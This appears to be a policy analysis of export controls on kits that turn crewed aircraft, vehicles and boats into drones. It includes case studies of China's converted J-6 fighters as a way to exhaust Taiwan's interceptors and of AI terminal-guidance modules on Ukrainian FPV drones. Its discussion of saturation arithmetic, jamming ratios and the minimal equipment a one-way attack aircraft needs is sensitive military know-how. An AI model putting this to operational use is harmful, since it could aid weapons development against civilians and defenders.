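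The clause is entry 9A012.b.3 in the US list, and the Federal Register printed the whole entry in January 2026. It controls equipment or components specially designed to convert a manned aircraft or airship into an unmanned one "controlled by 9A012.a". An exporter needs a licence, or a licence exception, to send such a kit anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened the thresholds for complete drones in August 2026, but the abstract published with that rule mentions no change to the conversion clause.

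The phrase "specially designed" works better for these kits than for most. The releases in the American definition apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, not to "equipment", which BIS uses to mean a set of parts that work together. A complete conversion kit is equipment, so no release applies to it, and a kit made to turn a crewed aircraft into a drone is specially designed almost by definition.

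The parts in a kit are easier to release from control than the kit itself. Suppose the kit includes a servo motor that already moves the controls in an ordinary autopilot for crewed light aircraft. Because an equivalent uncontrolled servo is in production, the clause doesn't cover the kit's servo when the maker sells it separately. The clause therefore covers a finished kit from one supplier more firmly than the same parts bought from five suppliers.

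The term "manned aircraft" raises a different difficulty, because some aircraft can fly with or without a pilot. Under the definition Wassenaar adopted in 2005, an aircraft that can take off, fly and navigate with nobody aboard is an unmanned aerial vehicle, even when a pilot is aboard. A kit that makes the pilot optional is therefore a conversion kit.

The clause applies only to equipment that converts a crewed aircraft, though. If a factory builds an uncrewed version of a helicopter from scratch, the clause does not cover the electronics, because nothing has been converted. Nor does it cover an autopilot for a machine that was always a drone. The entry originally had two neighbouring lines, one for equipment that controls drones remotely and one for guidance or control systems made for integration into them. Both are now empty and marked "Reserved". China, by contrast, now controls some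 drone autopilots.

The last words of the clause limit it to drones that 9A012.a controls, and that entry covers only non-military drones. Under the American lists, this appears to exclude the aircraft that had caused the alarm. The US Munitions List, in the eCFR, includes jet trainers used to prepare pilots for fighters, and covers aircraft "whether manned, unmanned, remotely piloted, or optionally piloted". An L-29 without a pilot would be a military drone, so a kit for it would fall under the controls on military aircraft parts. The kit would still need a licence, but under a different entry and possibly from a different department.

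The tie excludes very few civil aircraft. In January 2026 the entry covered drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some that can fly for only half an hour. Almost any crewed aircraft can stay up that long. BIS has since raised the threshold for its main national security controls to three hours. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the law firm Steptoe's account of the August rule, drones below three hours and 300 km, without certain sensitive equipment, can now go to most destinations without a licence. If BIS left the conversion clause as it stood in January, a kit that turns a crewed aircraft into such a drone still needs a licence, so the kit can face a stricter rule than the drone. This mismatch affects little beyond ultralights, because few crewed aircraft have such short endurance and range.

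### Helicopters

The best-tested kit of this sort is MATRIX, a set of flight software, computers and sensors from Sikorsky, Lockheed Martin's helicopter subsidiary. It can fly a helicopter from take-off to landing and choose a route around obstacles. Sikorsky began the work in 2013, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later paid for much of it. In February 2022 a Black Hawk with MATRIX flew for half an hour at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard. In October 2025 Sikorsky presented the U-Hawk, an older Black Hawk whose cockpit it had removed to make room for cargo.

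The Black Hawk is also the clearest example in this group of an aircraft that militaries already own in large numbers. The US Army has around 2,000, more than thirty other countries fly it, and many of the oldest are due for retirement. Converting one gives a military a heavy cargo drone for the price of a kit and a rebuild.

MATRIX's classification depends on the aircraft and the stage of the work. While the Pentagon is funding an aircraft's development, the Munitions List covers the aircraft and any parts specially designed for it, unless the contract identifies it as being for both civil and military use. That coverage ends when production starts. A production kit for an ordinary utility Black Hawk would then most likely fall under 9A610 on the Commerce list.

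Sikorsky has also flown its system on the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine civil aircraft that carries freight and passengers. A kit to fly a Caravan without a pilot would produce a civil drone and fall under the conversion clause. Either kit would go back on the Munitions List if it included a flight-control system that changes course by itself to avoid hostile threats, or a drone control system that lets several aircraft coordinate as a swarm.

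The conversion clause covers equipment and components, so exporters have to check the separate software entries to classify MATRIX's code. The entry that Wassenaar members added in 2005 covers software "specially designed or modified" for using drones. The word "modified" makes it broader than the hardware clause, because a general flight program may be covered once somebody adapts it to a controlled drone.

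Airbus's American arm is developing the MQ-72C for the US Marine Corps, which wants to move supplies to scattered units without risking crews. It is an uncrewed version of the UH-72 Lakota, a light utility helicopter derived from a civil Airbus model, and Shield AI supplies the autonomy software. The MQ-72C is still in development and has made fewer flights with nobody aboard than MATRIX.

The conversion clause probably doesn't affect the MQ-72C's classification, because the MQ-72C is a military aircraft in Pentagon-funded development, which is enough to place it and its special parts on the Munitions List for now. Its name may keep it there, since one line of the list covers US-origin aircraft whose original military designation is A, B, E, F, K, M, P, R or S. A new MQ-72C has an M, but the crewed UH-72 has a U and falls outside that line. An older UH-72 rebuilt as a drone would still have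 U as its original designation, so two nearly identical helicopters could start from different entries. Officials would probably reach a similar answer for both on other grounds, for example if the drone is meant to carry military equipment that is itself on the list.

Both helicopters are also large enough to fall into the MTCR's Category I once they can fly uncrewed, even if they are used to deliver water and ammunition.

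### Trucks and boats

Under American rules, removing the driver from a truck does not change its export class, although removing the pilot from an aircraft can move it into a stricter one. The State Department confirmed in the Federal Register (2025) that how a ground vehicle is controlled or moves does not affect whether the Munitions List covers it.

The list instead controls kits specially designed to convert a listed ground vehicle into an unmanned or "driver-optional" one. To qualify, a kit must contain at least equipment for remote or autonomous steering, equipment for acceleration and braking, and a control system. This test is more concrete than the one in the aircraft clause because an official can check it by inspecting the kit. A kit that lacks one of these three components is still controlled, because parts specially designed for the listed vehicles fall under 0A606, the Commerce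 entry for military vehicles.

Otherwise, a kit's classification depends on the vehicle it is made for. The listed vehicles are mainly tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, armed vehicles and armoured carriers, including the M113, a tracked American carrier from the 1960s that dozens of armies still own. In 2020 the US Army ran trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers controlled modified M113s from other vehicles. A driving kit made for an M113 is a munition, one made for an unarmoured army truck belongs under 0A606, and one made for a commercial lorry may match no entry.

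A single product can span these classes. Kodiak, a Californian company, makes a driving system that has run driverless lorries hauling sand for an oilfield company in Texas since the beginning of 2025. The system has the most routine commercial use of any kit discussed here. Kodiak also won a contract for the US Army's work on robotic combat vehicles. The army and commercial versions may differ in little more than their brackets. If Kodiak can show that it developed the shared parts for lorries as well as army vehicles, the finished army kit may stay controlled while most of its parts do not.

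For boats, the Munitions List bases control on what the system can do. It covers control and monitoring systems for autonomous unmanned vessels that can perceive their surroundings and make the decisions needed to navigate, avoid fixed and moving hazards, and obey the rules of the road "without human intervention". The entry has no "specially designed" requirement, and it applies to systems for survey boats as well as warships.

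A civil kit can be a munition. Sea Machines, a Boston company, sells control systems for tugs and other workboats. In 2021 a tug using its technology travelled about 1,000 nautical miles around Denmark under the command of officers in Boston, with mariners aboard as a precaution. A company selling such systems has to work out whether its product still relies on those officers. If it does, the Munitions List entry may not apply. If a later software version works without them, the same hardware on the same tug could change from an ordinary commercial item to one the list marks as significant military equipment, which brings extra paperwork. The kit that robotises an M113 is not marked that way.

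The uncrewed boats that have done damage in war needed far less capability than the Munitions List entry describes. In January 2017 Yemen's Houthi movement hit a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed explosive boat. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, examined a similar Houthi boat and reported that it had begun as a patrol craft supplied to Yemen's coast guard before the war. Its guidance system steered toward stored positions and could follow a target in a camera picture, but it did not need to obey the rules of the road at sea.

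### Light aircraft and the cargo business

Embention, a Spanish company, makes autopilots for drones and also markets them for aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The autopilots are established products, but the evidence for the conversions comes mostly from the company. Its exports fall under the EU's dual-use list, which follows Wassenaar's, and EU law has no counterpart to the detailed American definition of "specially designed". A package that Embention assembled to convert one particular light aircraft would fit the conversion clause. An autopilot that it sells to any customer, for new drones as well as old aeroplanes, is hard to describe as specially designed for conversion. It would have fitted better under the entry on control systems made for drones, but Wassenaar members have since removed that entry's text.

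SkyRunner, an American company, builds an off-road buggy that flies under a fabric wing like a powered parachute. It is unclear whether the clause would cover a kit to fly one uncrewed. BIS defines an aircraft as having fixed, swivelling, rotary or tilting wings, and a fabric canopy doesn't obviously match any of these. If the buggy is an aircraft, the clause covers the kit as long as the converted buggy can fly beyond its operator's sight for long enough. If it isn't, the general rules about the customer and the purpose apply instead. The question matters less than it does for a Caravan, because an uncrewed buggy would carry a modest load over a modest distance.

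Freight companies want the larger aircraft. Small cargo planes fly short routes for long hours, pilots are a large share of the cost, and remote communities depend on the service. Reliable Robotics, another Californian company, flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in November 2023 while a pilot supervised from the ground, and has been seeking the US aviation regulator's approval for its system. Cessna has delivered more than 3,000 Caravans to operators in roughly 100 countries.

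A Caravan can carry about a tonne and fly far more than 300 km, so once it can fly without a pilot it is a Category I system, in the same class as a large cruise missile. The partners almost certainly didn't intend to presume denial for parcel planes, but the definition depends on how much an aircraft can carry and how far, whatever the cargo, and an owner could put the aircraft to a different use after delivery. When the United States opened a licence exception in January 2026 for some cargo and crop-spraying drones going to close allies, it excluded those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

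Civil sales would also weaken the clause over time without any amendment. Makers of these systems expect to sell them first, or also, as an aid to a pilot who stays aboard. Once the actuators, computers and sensors are in production for crewed civil aircraft, each has an uncontrolled equivalent that can exempt it under the "specially designed" test. The complete kit might still count as conversion equipment, but its maker could argue that it was developed to assist a pilot and that flying without one is only one setting. BIS could reject that argument for a kit that lands an aircraft with an empty cockpit, but would have more trouble doing so for one that does everything except taxi.

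Supporters of the clause reasonably answer that a certified civil kit is a poor choice for a smuggler. Its maker knows which aircraft each unit went into, a mechanic has to install and maintain it, and the regulator keeps records of the aircraft. Licensing adds one more check to a trade that already has many, with little burden on an honest seller.

An attacker doesn't need most of what a freight company pays for. A cargo aircraft has to fly every day for years, landing safely, avoiding other traffic and coping with any engine failure, and certification consists largely of proving that it will. A one-way weapon only has to take off and hold a course to its target. Iraq couldn't do that reliably with a jet trainer in the 1990s, when small satellite-guided autopilots were rare and expensive, but Ukraine did it with a sport aircraft in 2024, when hobby shops sold such autopilots. The conversion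 clause applies most firmly to the expensive finished kit that an airline would buy, and only loosely to ordinary parts that a workshop assembles for a single flight.

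## China's conversion of J-6 fighters into drones

China appears to have converted hundreds of old J-6 fighters into drones, something Iraq tried and failed to do with its L-29 trainers. The J-6 is a Chinese-built version of the Soviet MiG-19, a twin-engined supersonic fighter of the 1950s. Deliveries began in 1964 and production ended in 1986 after more than 5,000 aircraft, according to Preligens, a company that analyses satellite images. Asia Times puts the total at over 4,500. The air force formally retired the J-6 in June 2010, when some of the remaining aircraft had already been flying without pilots for fifteen years.

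Chinese engineers started with target drones, which give pilots and missile crews realistic practice. *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, dates the first successful test of a converted MiG-15 target drone to 1984. A J-6 target drone followed in 1995, and an attack version came later.

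The public first saw a converted J-6 up close in September 2025, at the Changchun Air Show in north-east China. Photographs in The Aviationist's *China's Legacy J-6 Converted Into UAV Shown Publicly for the First Time* (2025) show a cockpit without a pilot's seat. Guo, Fan and Liu's *推进多机型协同发展* (2025) reports the details from the sign beside the aircraft. According to the sign, engineers had removed the cannon, ejection seat and external fuel tanks, and added an automatic flight-control system, an autopilot, extra wing pylons and a terrain-matching navigation system. The sign listed the aircraft's uses as attacks and target practice.

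### What satellite images show and what analysts infer

The best-known figures come from J. Michael Dahm, a former US naval intelligence officer. He compiled the data for the *China Airpower Tracker* (2026), a map of Chinese air bases that the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank, built from satellite images and other public sources. In March 2026 he told Reuters that China had converted more than 500 J-6s and based 200 or more at six airfields near the Taiwan Strait, five in Fujian Province and one in Guangdong.

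Other analysts can check the airfield figure using satellite images, because a J-6's swept wings and stubby body are easy to recognise from above. They can't check the number of conversions this way, because a converted J-6 looks the same in the images as an unconverted one.

In *Hardened Shelters and UCAVs*, a Mitchell Institute paper, Rice (2022) counted 235 old aircraft in December 2021 images of an inland airfield in Lushan County, Henan Province, which he called a conversion facility. But he took his total of 580 J-6 drones from published reports. A 2016 article on a Chinese news site put the number at 300 and dismissed a rumour of 3,000. These estimates put the fleet in the hundreds, but analysts may be repeating one another, and the fleet shrinks whenever a jet is shot down in target practice.

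Aita started from a July 2022 image of Longtian, a coastal airfield in Fujian, that showed J-6s on the same apron as modern J-16 strike fighters. Air forces rarely mix types like this at a forward base, because each needs its own spare parts and mechanics. Aita looked for the source of the J-6s and found many more at an inland field he calls Baofeng, at coordinates within about 100 metres of Rice's conversion facility. Rice identifies the site as a conversion plant, but Aita thinks it is mainly a depot for testing and storing retired aircraft, with an aviation museum at its southern end.

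Aita assumes that pilots flew the J-6s to the coast, and he identifies external fuel tanks on the ones at Longtian. The aircraft at Changchun, however, had no seat and, according to its sign, no external tanks. Ground crews could have removed the seats after the jets arrived, or China may keep a version that a pilot can still fly. If pilots did fly the jets in, some of those in the 2022 image may not have been drones yet.

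Aita presents one-way attack as a hypothesis. The J-6s at Longtian could also be targets for the J-16 crews, or decoys meant to draw missiles while parked. There is stronger evidence that the J-6 drones have some attack role. The Changchun sign lists one, and the public records of Chinese air units that Rice used place J-6 drones in an attack-drone brigade with a detachment at Longtian, though how China would use them is still mostly inference.

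### A preset route or something more

Terrain matching is a cruise-missile technique from the Cold War. A radar altimeter measures the height of the ground along the flight path, and a computer compares that profile with a stored map to work out where the aircraft is. It needs no satellite signal, but it doesn't work over water. Longtian is about 224 km from Taipei, mostly across sea, and a J-6 flying at 900 km/h would cover that distance in fifteen minutes. Until it reached land, the aircraft would depend on inertial sensors, which drift, or on satellite signals, which Taiwan could jam.

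Dahm expects China to use the jets more like cruise missiles than like autonomous or remotely controlled drones. According to The Aviationist, outsiders do not know whether the aircraft is fully autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely flown. Nothing in the published description suggests that it can find or choose a target. Some J-6s probably have a radio link, since range controllers need to turn a target drone or destroy it if it strays. For a one-way attack, the aircraft needs only the coordinates of a fixed object such as a radar or runway, as a satellite-guided bomb does.

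Rice lists air-to-air missiles, bombs and rockets that the jets might carry, but he bases the list on the crewed versions. To fire a missile at another aircraft, a converted jet would need a sensor to find the target and a person or program to identify it, and the sign at Changchun mentions neither. Flying the jet into a target takes much less equipment.

### Using up interceptors

A senior Taiwanese security official told Lague that the drones' main purpose is to exhaust Taiwan's air defences in the first wave of an attack. Chinese state media have described a similar role. Guo and colleagues quote the military expert Wang Jintao as saying that such drones can use up an opponent's munitions and prepare the way for later operations. Taiwan would have reason to fire at the J-6s because, according to Army Recognition's *China positions hundreds of potential drone-converted J-6W fighters near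 Taiwan* (2026), an air-defence radar cannot reliably tell a J-6 drone from a modern J-16.

Asia Times cites estimates by Tianran Xu of the Open Nuclear Network that in 2025 Taiwan had about 380 PAC-3 and 200 older PAC-2 missiles for its American Patriot launchers. It also had at least 400 Tien Kung-3 and more than 400 Tien Kung-2 missiles, which it makes itself. Together, that is roughly 1,380 long-range interceptors. If Taiwan fires two at each target, a wave of 200 J-6s would use 400 interceptors, or 29% of the stock, and a wave of 500 would use 1,000, or 72%.

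The effect on particular missile types would be more severe. Taiwan would want to save its PAC-3s and Tien Kung-3s for ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop. That leaves about 600 interceptors for aircraft, and intercepting 300 J-6s would use them all. If China launched 500, Taiwan would have to fire 400 of its 780 PAC-3s and Tien Kung-3s at the fifty-year-old fighters, let some through, or find another way to shoot them down.

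Army Recognition's scenario uses larger numbers, with 1,000 J-6s against 1,200 to 1,800 interceptors. It assumes that Taiwan would stop 80% of the jets, leaving 200 to get through with about 50 tonnes of explosives. But at two interceptors per jet, Taiwan could engage only 600 to 900 of them. If it destroyed 80% of the jets it engaged, 280 to 520 of the 1,000 would get through. A wave of 1,000 is also about double Dahm's estimate of the number converted.

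These calculations count only long-range ground-launched missiles. Taiwan also has fighters and shorter-range missiles, and a J-6 on a preset route can't dodge. Very cheap defences are less likely to help. Peter Layton, a retired Australian air force officer, told Lague that Ukraine's small interceptor drones would be ineffective and that a J-6 "would need a proper expensive missile". On 8 May 2026 Taiwan's legislature passed a special arms budget without the NT$335 billion the government wanted for drones and counter-drone systems (Taipei Times, 2026). The 635 portable anti-drone systems in that proposal were unlikely to stop a jet that weighs more than five tonnes empty.

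China has published no accuracy figures for the converted J-6, so the damage it would do on arrival is uncertain. A 5.5-tonne aircraft at 900 km/h has the kinetic energy of about 40 kg of TNT, so most of the damage would come from the explosives on board and any remaining fuel, although Aita argues that the impact alone would be destructive.

### The cost, and the American QF-16

A PAC-3 interceptor costs about 3.7 million dollars and a Tien Kung-3 about 620,000, according to figures from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported by Asia Times. Firing two at each J-6 would therefore cost Taiwan about 7.4 million dollars with PAC-3s or 1.24 million with Tien Kung-3s. Rice calls the conversion relatively cheap, but China has published no price. The airframes were already in stock, and the air force paid for them decades ago.

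The closest comparison is the QF-16, an American target drone. Boeing takes retired F-16 fighters, many of them from storage in Arizona, and adds equipment that lets controllers on the ground fly them. The QF-16 first flew with nobody aboard in September 2013, and it replaced a similar conversion of the F-4 Phantom. The US Air Force ordered more than a hundred. Under the production contracts of the 2010s, each conversion cost roughly one to two million dollars.

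A J-6 at that price would cost China about as much as the two Tien Kung-3s that Taiwan fired at it, so China would gain little on cost unless Taiwan used Patriots. But a J-6 is probably much cheaper to convert than a QF-16, which often survives its mission and flies again. The QF-16 keeps its cockpit so that a pilot can fly it when needed. It also carries equipment that records how close a missile passed, and a charge to destroy the aircraft if controllers lose control of it. A jet for a single flight needs none of this except perhaps the charge. If each J-6 cost 200,000 dollars, an invented figure, Taiwan would spend six times as much as China with Tien Kung-3s and 37 times as much with PAC-3s.

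The US and Chinese air forces began with the same idea, and their conversions still have much in common. An air force that can fly an old fighter as a target already has most of what it needs to fly one into a building. The US Air Force converts F-16s into QF-16s to test weapons and train crews, and China's sign also lists target practice as a use for the J-6. Dahm's figure of more than 500 may therefore include some jets meant for practice.

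### Getting the jets off the ground

Engine life limits a J-6 drone less than it limited the fighter. The engines, from a 1950s Soviet design, needed frequent overhauls in service, but a one-way flight to Taiwan takes less than half an hour. The larger risk is that an engine left idle for years may not start or run at full power. Seals harden, fuel lines corrode, and many of the inland J-6s are parked outdoors. Rice argues that drones need less maintenance than crewed fighters and suit long storage. That is plausible for aircraft that seldom fly, though China has published no failure rates. If a quarter of 200 jets failed to take off or crashed on the way, Taiwan would use 300 interceptors against them instead of 400.

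The jets also need runways, unlike attack drones that launch from trucks. If 200 J-6s were spread evenly over six airfields with one runway each, and one took off every two minutes, the last would leave after a little over an hour. Army Recognition assumes a rate of 100 to 250 launches an hour across all bases. The airfields would also be busy with modern fighters, and Taiwan could strike them. Dahm thinks China would launch all the drones in the first hours because the bases are vulnerable to counter-attack.

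China has prepared for such attacks. Rice counted 126 hardened shelters at five coastal airfields, 94 of them partly buried and camouflaged. Each buried shelter measures about 30 by 20 metres, enough for one modern fighter or perhaps three J-6s, so together they could hide between 94 and 282 J-6s. Rice suggests China could launch the drones first and then fill the empty shelters with modern fighters. Chinese crews also train to repair bombed runways, and a researcher he quotes thinks they could finish within three hours under ideal conditions.

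China stopped building J-6s forty years ago, so it can't easily replace the ones it launches or shoots down in training. Army Recognition considers a reserve of 1,000 to 3,000 usable airframes, but no published count supports a number that high. The later J-7, China's version of the MiG-21, could add to the supply. A sign at the 2018 Zhuhai air show listed it for conversion, along with the J-8 fighter and the Q-5 attack aircraft, but no images of unmanned J-7s or J-8s had surfaced by September 2025.

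### What would apply if China sold one

China built the J-6 itself and converts it on its own airfields for its own air force. As with Russia's glide kits, there is no export for a licensing official to review, unless the drone uses foreign components. China is on the US list of missile concerns, so the US end-use rule would cover even an ordinary part if the exporter knew it was for a J-6 drone. There is no public evidence that the J-6 drone contains foreign parts, and a system that first flew in 1995 doesn't need modern chips.

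If China sold a converted jet, the jet's classification would depend on its range and payload. The table gives the figures Rice reports from the 2018 sign.

| Aircraft | Payload | Range |
|---|---|---|
| J-6 | 500 kg | 1,690 km |
| Q-5 | 1,500 kg | 2,000 km |
| J-7 | 1,500 kg | 2,200 km |
| J-8 | 4,500 kg | 2,200 km |
| MTCR Category I threshold | 500 kg | 300 km |

The J-6 meets the payload threshold exactly. The sign's figures match those in Nanchang Hangkong University's *歼-6战斗机*, a data sheet for the crewed fighter, so they probably repeat the old aircraft's specifications and are not test results for the drone. The Mitchell Institute's *J-6 Technical Data* page lists the same payload and range for the drone version. Asia Times, citing the South China Morning Post, gives lower figures of 250 kg and 700 km.

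A seller's argument that the lower payload puts the drone in Category II would largely fail, because partners also consider what a system could carry with less fuel. The university's sheet gives an empty weight of 5,447 kg and a maximum take-off weight of 7,560 kg, which leaves 2,113 kg for fuel and payload together. The jet could therefore carry up to 1,863 kg of fuel with a 250 kg payload, or 1,613 kg with a 500 kg payload, which is 13% less. If range falls in proportion, a jet that flies 700 km with the lighter load would fly about 600 km with the heavier one, twice the Category I distance. A bomb under the wing adds drag, but not nearly enough to halve the range. The estimate also ignores the weight freed by removing the pilot, seat and guns.

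A J-6 drone is therefore very likely a Category I system, and an MTCR partner that wanted to export one would face the presumption of denial. The crewed version of the same jet would fall under the crewed-aircraft exclusion. China is not a partner. It published its own missile export list in 2002 and applied to join in 2004, but the partners did not admit it. Beijing would decide for itself whether to allow a sale, and partners could only object or impose sanctions.

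A sale of the kit alone would be harder to notice. If the seller were in an MTCR partner country, the regime's annex would cover much of the kit through its notes on conversion, and it also lists terrain contour mapping equipment. China exported the J-7 to many countries as the F-7 and still supports some of those fleets. A Chinese company could ship an autopilot for one of them as part of a routine upgrade, and an outside observer would have little reason to ask whether it was meant to replace the pilot.

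China may soon offer aircraft that are easier to convert into drones. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) describes a model, shown at the December 2026 Zhuhai air show, of a fighter that one production line would build with or without a cockpit. The fighter is still only a concept, with a planned external payload of about 3,400 kg. Only the uncrewed version would leave the factory as a Category I drone, but a buyer of the crewed version would own an aircraft whose maker had already designed the equipment to fly it without a pilot.

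### Who else owns old fighters

North Korea is the other country with a large fleet of J-6s. Public estimates put the fleet at about 100, along with up to 150 MiG-21s and J-7s. Pakistan retired its J-6s in 2002, and almost no Soviet-built MiG-19s remain in service. UN Security Council resolutions already ban arms sales to North Korea, including conversion kits, whatever the range or payload of the aircraft, but other states might not enforce the ban.

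Many more countries have the MiG-21 or the J-7. Recent estimates give Pakistan about 50 J-7s and Bangladesh about 35. Egypt has several dozen MiG-21s and J-7s, many of them no longer in regular use. Iran has fewer than 20 J-7s, and Nigeria, Tanzania, Zimbabwe, Namibia, Angola and Mozambique each have between a handful and about 20 of one type or the other. India retired its last MiG-21s in September 2025, Croatia in 2024, Romania in 2023 and Vietnam in 2015. These numbers are rough because published fleet lists often leave out retired aircraft in storage, which are the most likely candidates for conversion, and count others that have not flown for years.

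North Korea is probably the only country besides China with enough of these fighters to launch more than a hundred at once. Most other owners could launch a few dozen at best, and they would have to develop or buy the flight controls first. A few dozen could still matter against a neighbour with two or three air-defence batteries.

Utility aircraft can also be converted into drones. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old An-2 biplanes it already owned toward Armenian positions without crews, so that the air defences would fire and reveal their locations. The An-2 is a Soviet utility aircraft from the 1940s that can carry more than a tonne and fly over 800 km, so an uncrewed one also exceeds the Category I thresholds.

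## Target-tracking modules on small attack drones in Ukraine

A converted J-6 needs only the coordinates of a fixed target, but the small attack drones on the front line in Ukraine go after targets that can move, such as trucks, guns and people. A pilot usually steers them by hand until they hit. Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, quadcopters flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the nose camera's picture. Since 2024, Ukrainian units have been fitting some of them with modules that take over the steering for the last few hundred metres. Some modules cost less than $100.

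### Why the radio link fails

A pilot's commands reach the drone by radio, and a jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Whether a command gets through depends on how strong the two signals are when they arrive. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so

$$\frac{S}{J} = \frac{P_s}{P_j}\left(\frac{d_j}{d_s}\right)^2$$

where *S* and *J* are the strengths of the pilot's signal and the jamming at the drone, $P_s$ and $P_j$ are the powers of the two transmitters, and $d_s$ and $d_j$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose a pilot sits 10 km from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as his own transmitter. When the drone is 300 metres from the truck, the jamming is about 1,000 times stronger than his commands. Better antennas and changes of frequency improve the ratio, but it still gets worse all through the final approach.

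Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). She describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Even when the link between pilot and drone works, it can lag by two or three seconds, which is a long time when the target is a moving vehicle.

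With a terminal-guidance module, the pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds the target in the video and marks it. The software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it without further commands. In the demonstration Bondar saw, the pilot flipped one switch and a red square closed around a moving truck.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies to systems that can "select and engage targets" without an operator. These modules engage only targets that an operator has selected. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper that Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in June 2026, concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job unaided, and that a single FPV strike still takes three to six people.

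A tracking module helps only once the pilot has flown the drone close enough to see the target. A portable jammer matters little if the pilot can lock on from outside its radius. A large jammer may cut the link several kilometres earlier, when there is nothing on the screen to lock on to. For such cases, VGI-9, which manufacturers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used systems, has a separate mode, a simple autopilot that needs no AI, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

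### Suppliers, prices and numbers

The Fourth Law, founded in Kyiv in 2023, makes the best-documented module, the TFL-1. Bondar gives its price as 50 to 100 dollars. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports a price of around 70 dollars in October 2025, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts it at about 100.

The Fourth Law first sold the module to units and drone makers as an add-on. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy began building it into one of its standard drones, which costs 18,500 hryvnias (roughly 450 dollars), according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. The Fourth Law's own night-flying drone, the Lupynis-10, has a thermal camera and costs 48,000 hryvnias (about 1,100 dollars), according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. By July 2026 another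 of Ukraine's biggest FPV producers had a certified model with the module in the state catalogue, DroneXL reports.

Army units can order some of these drones themselves from an online marketplace run by Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme. They buy them with "E-points", which they earn for confirmed strikes. Repeat orders are modest evidence that a module works, because a unit that wastes points has fewer left for other equipment.

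The largest foreign order went to Auterion, an American-German software company whose Skynode computer lets a manually flown drone guide itself to a target. In July 2025 the company announced that it would deliver 33,000 kits to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon-funded contract, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, promised delivery by the end of that year and said the contract was ten times larger than the previous one, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, which cites the Financial Times. The contract comes to about $1,500 a kit, perhaps twenty times the price of a TFL-1.

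The kits' intended uses may explain part of that gap. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* describes them as mainly for interceptor drones, which have to catch other aircraft, while Defence Industry Europe describes strike kits for manually operated drones in general. The contract price may also cover software updates and support.

NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules, and by the summer of 2025 its software could lock on to a target from up to 2 km away.

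These numbers are small for this war. In 2024, Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones, of which 10,000, or about half a percent, were AI-enhanced. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on half of its drones in 2025. In September 2025, Azhnyuk predicted that most drones at the front would have such a system within six to nine months.

On 1 December 2026 The Fourth Law merged with Odd Systems, a Kyiv camera maker. *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that their combined products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers, and that more than 70 military units use the autonomy systems. UAS Vision had counted roughly 20 brigades a year or so earlier. The drone figure comes from the companies and includes ordinary cameras as well as guidance modules, so the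 number of modules could be far lower. Ukraine also uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. If the companies had equipped 400,000 drones since 2023 and the army used 200,000 a month, those drones would last two months.

### Hit rates and who counted them

The most quoted figures come from Bondar, who writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers in interviews, but her study doesn't use a log of launches. Some of the interviewees sell the equipment, and the rest may have been repeating a figure that already circulated among them, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

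Her baseline also depends heavily on the pilot. Operators told her that small FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. A rise to 70 to 80% is an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times for a skilled pilot and 3.5 to 8 times against the low baseline, so the "three to four times" in her summary is at the cautious end of her data. If the better crews received the modules first, a simple comparison of drones with and without them would count some of the effect of the crews' skill as an effect of the modules.

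What counts as a hit also matters. Bondar notes that drone operators accept a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone probably hits the tank somewhere. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 study from a London defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the sector and the operators' skill. Most of those that did hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. A module that steers the drone to the centre of the camera image does little to help it destroy the vehicle.

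Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that, by his own count, 43% of his team's sorties ended with the drone hitting the intended target and exploding. He doesn't give the number of sorties, and the figure covers one team in one hard-fought sector. The drones were radio-controlled and had no target-tracking module, so the figure is a baseline and doesn't directly measure how much a module improves the hit rate.

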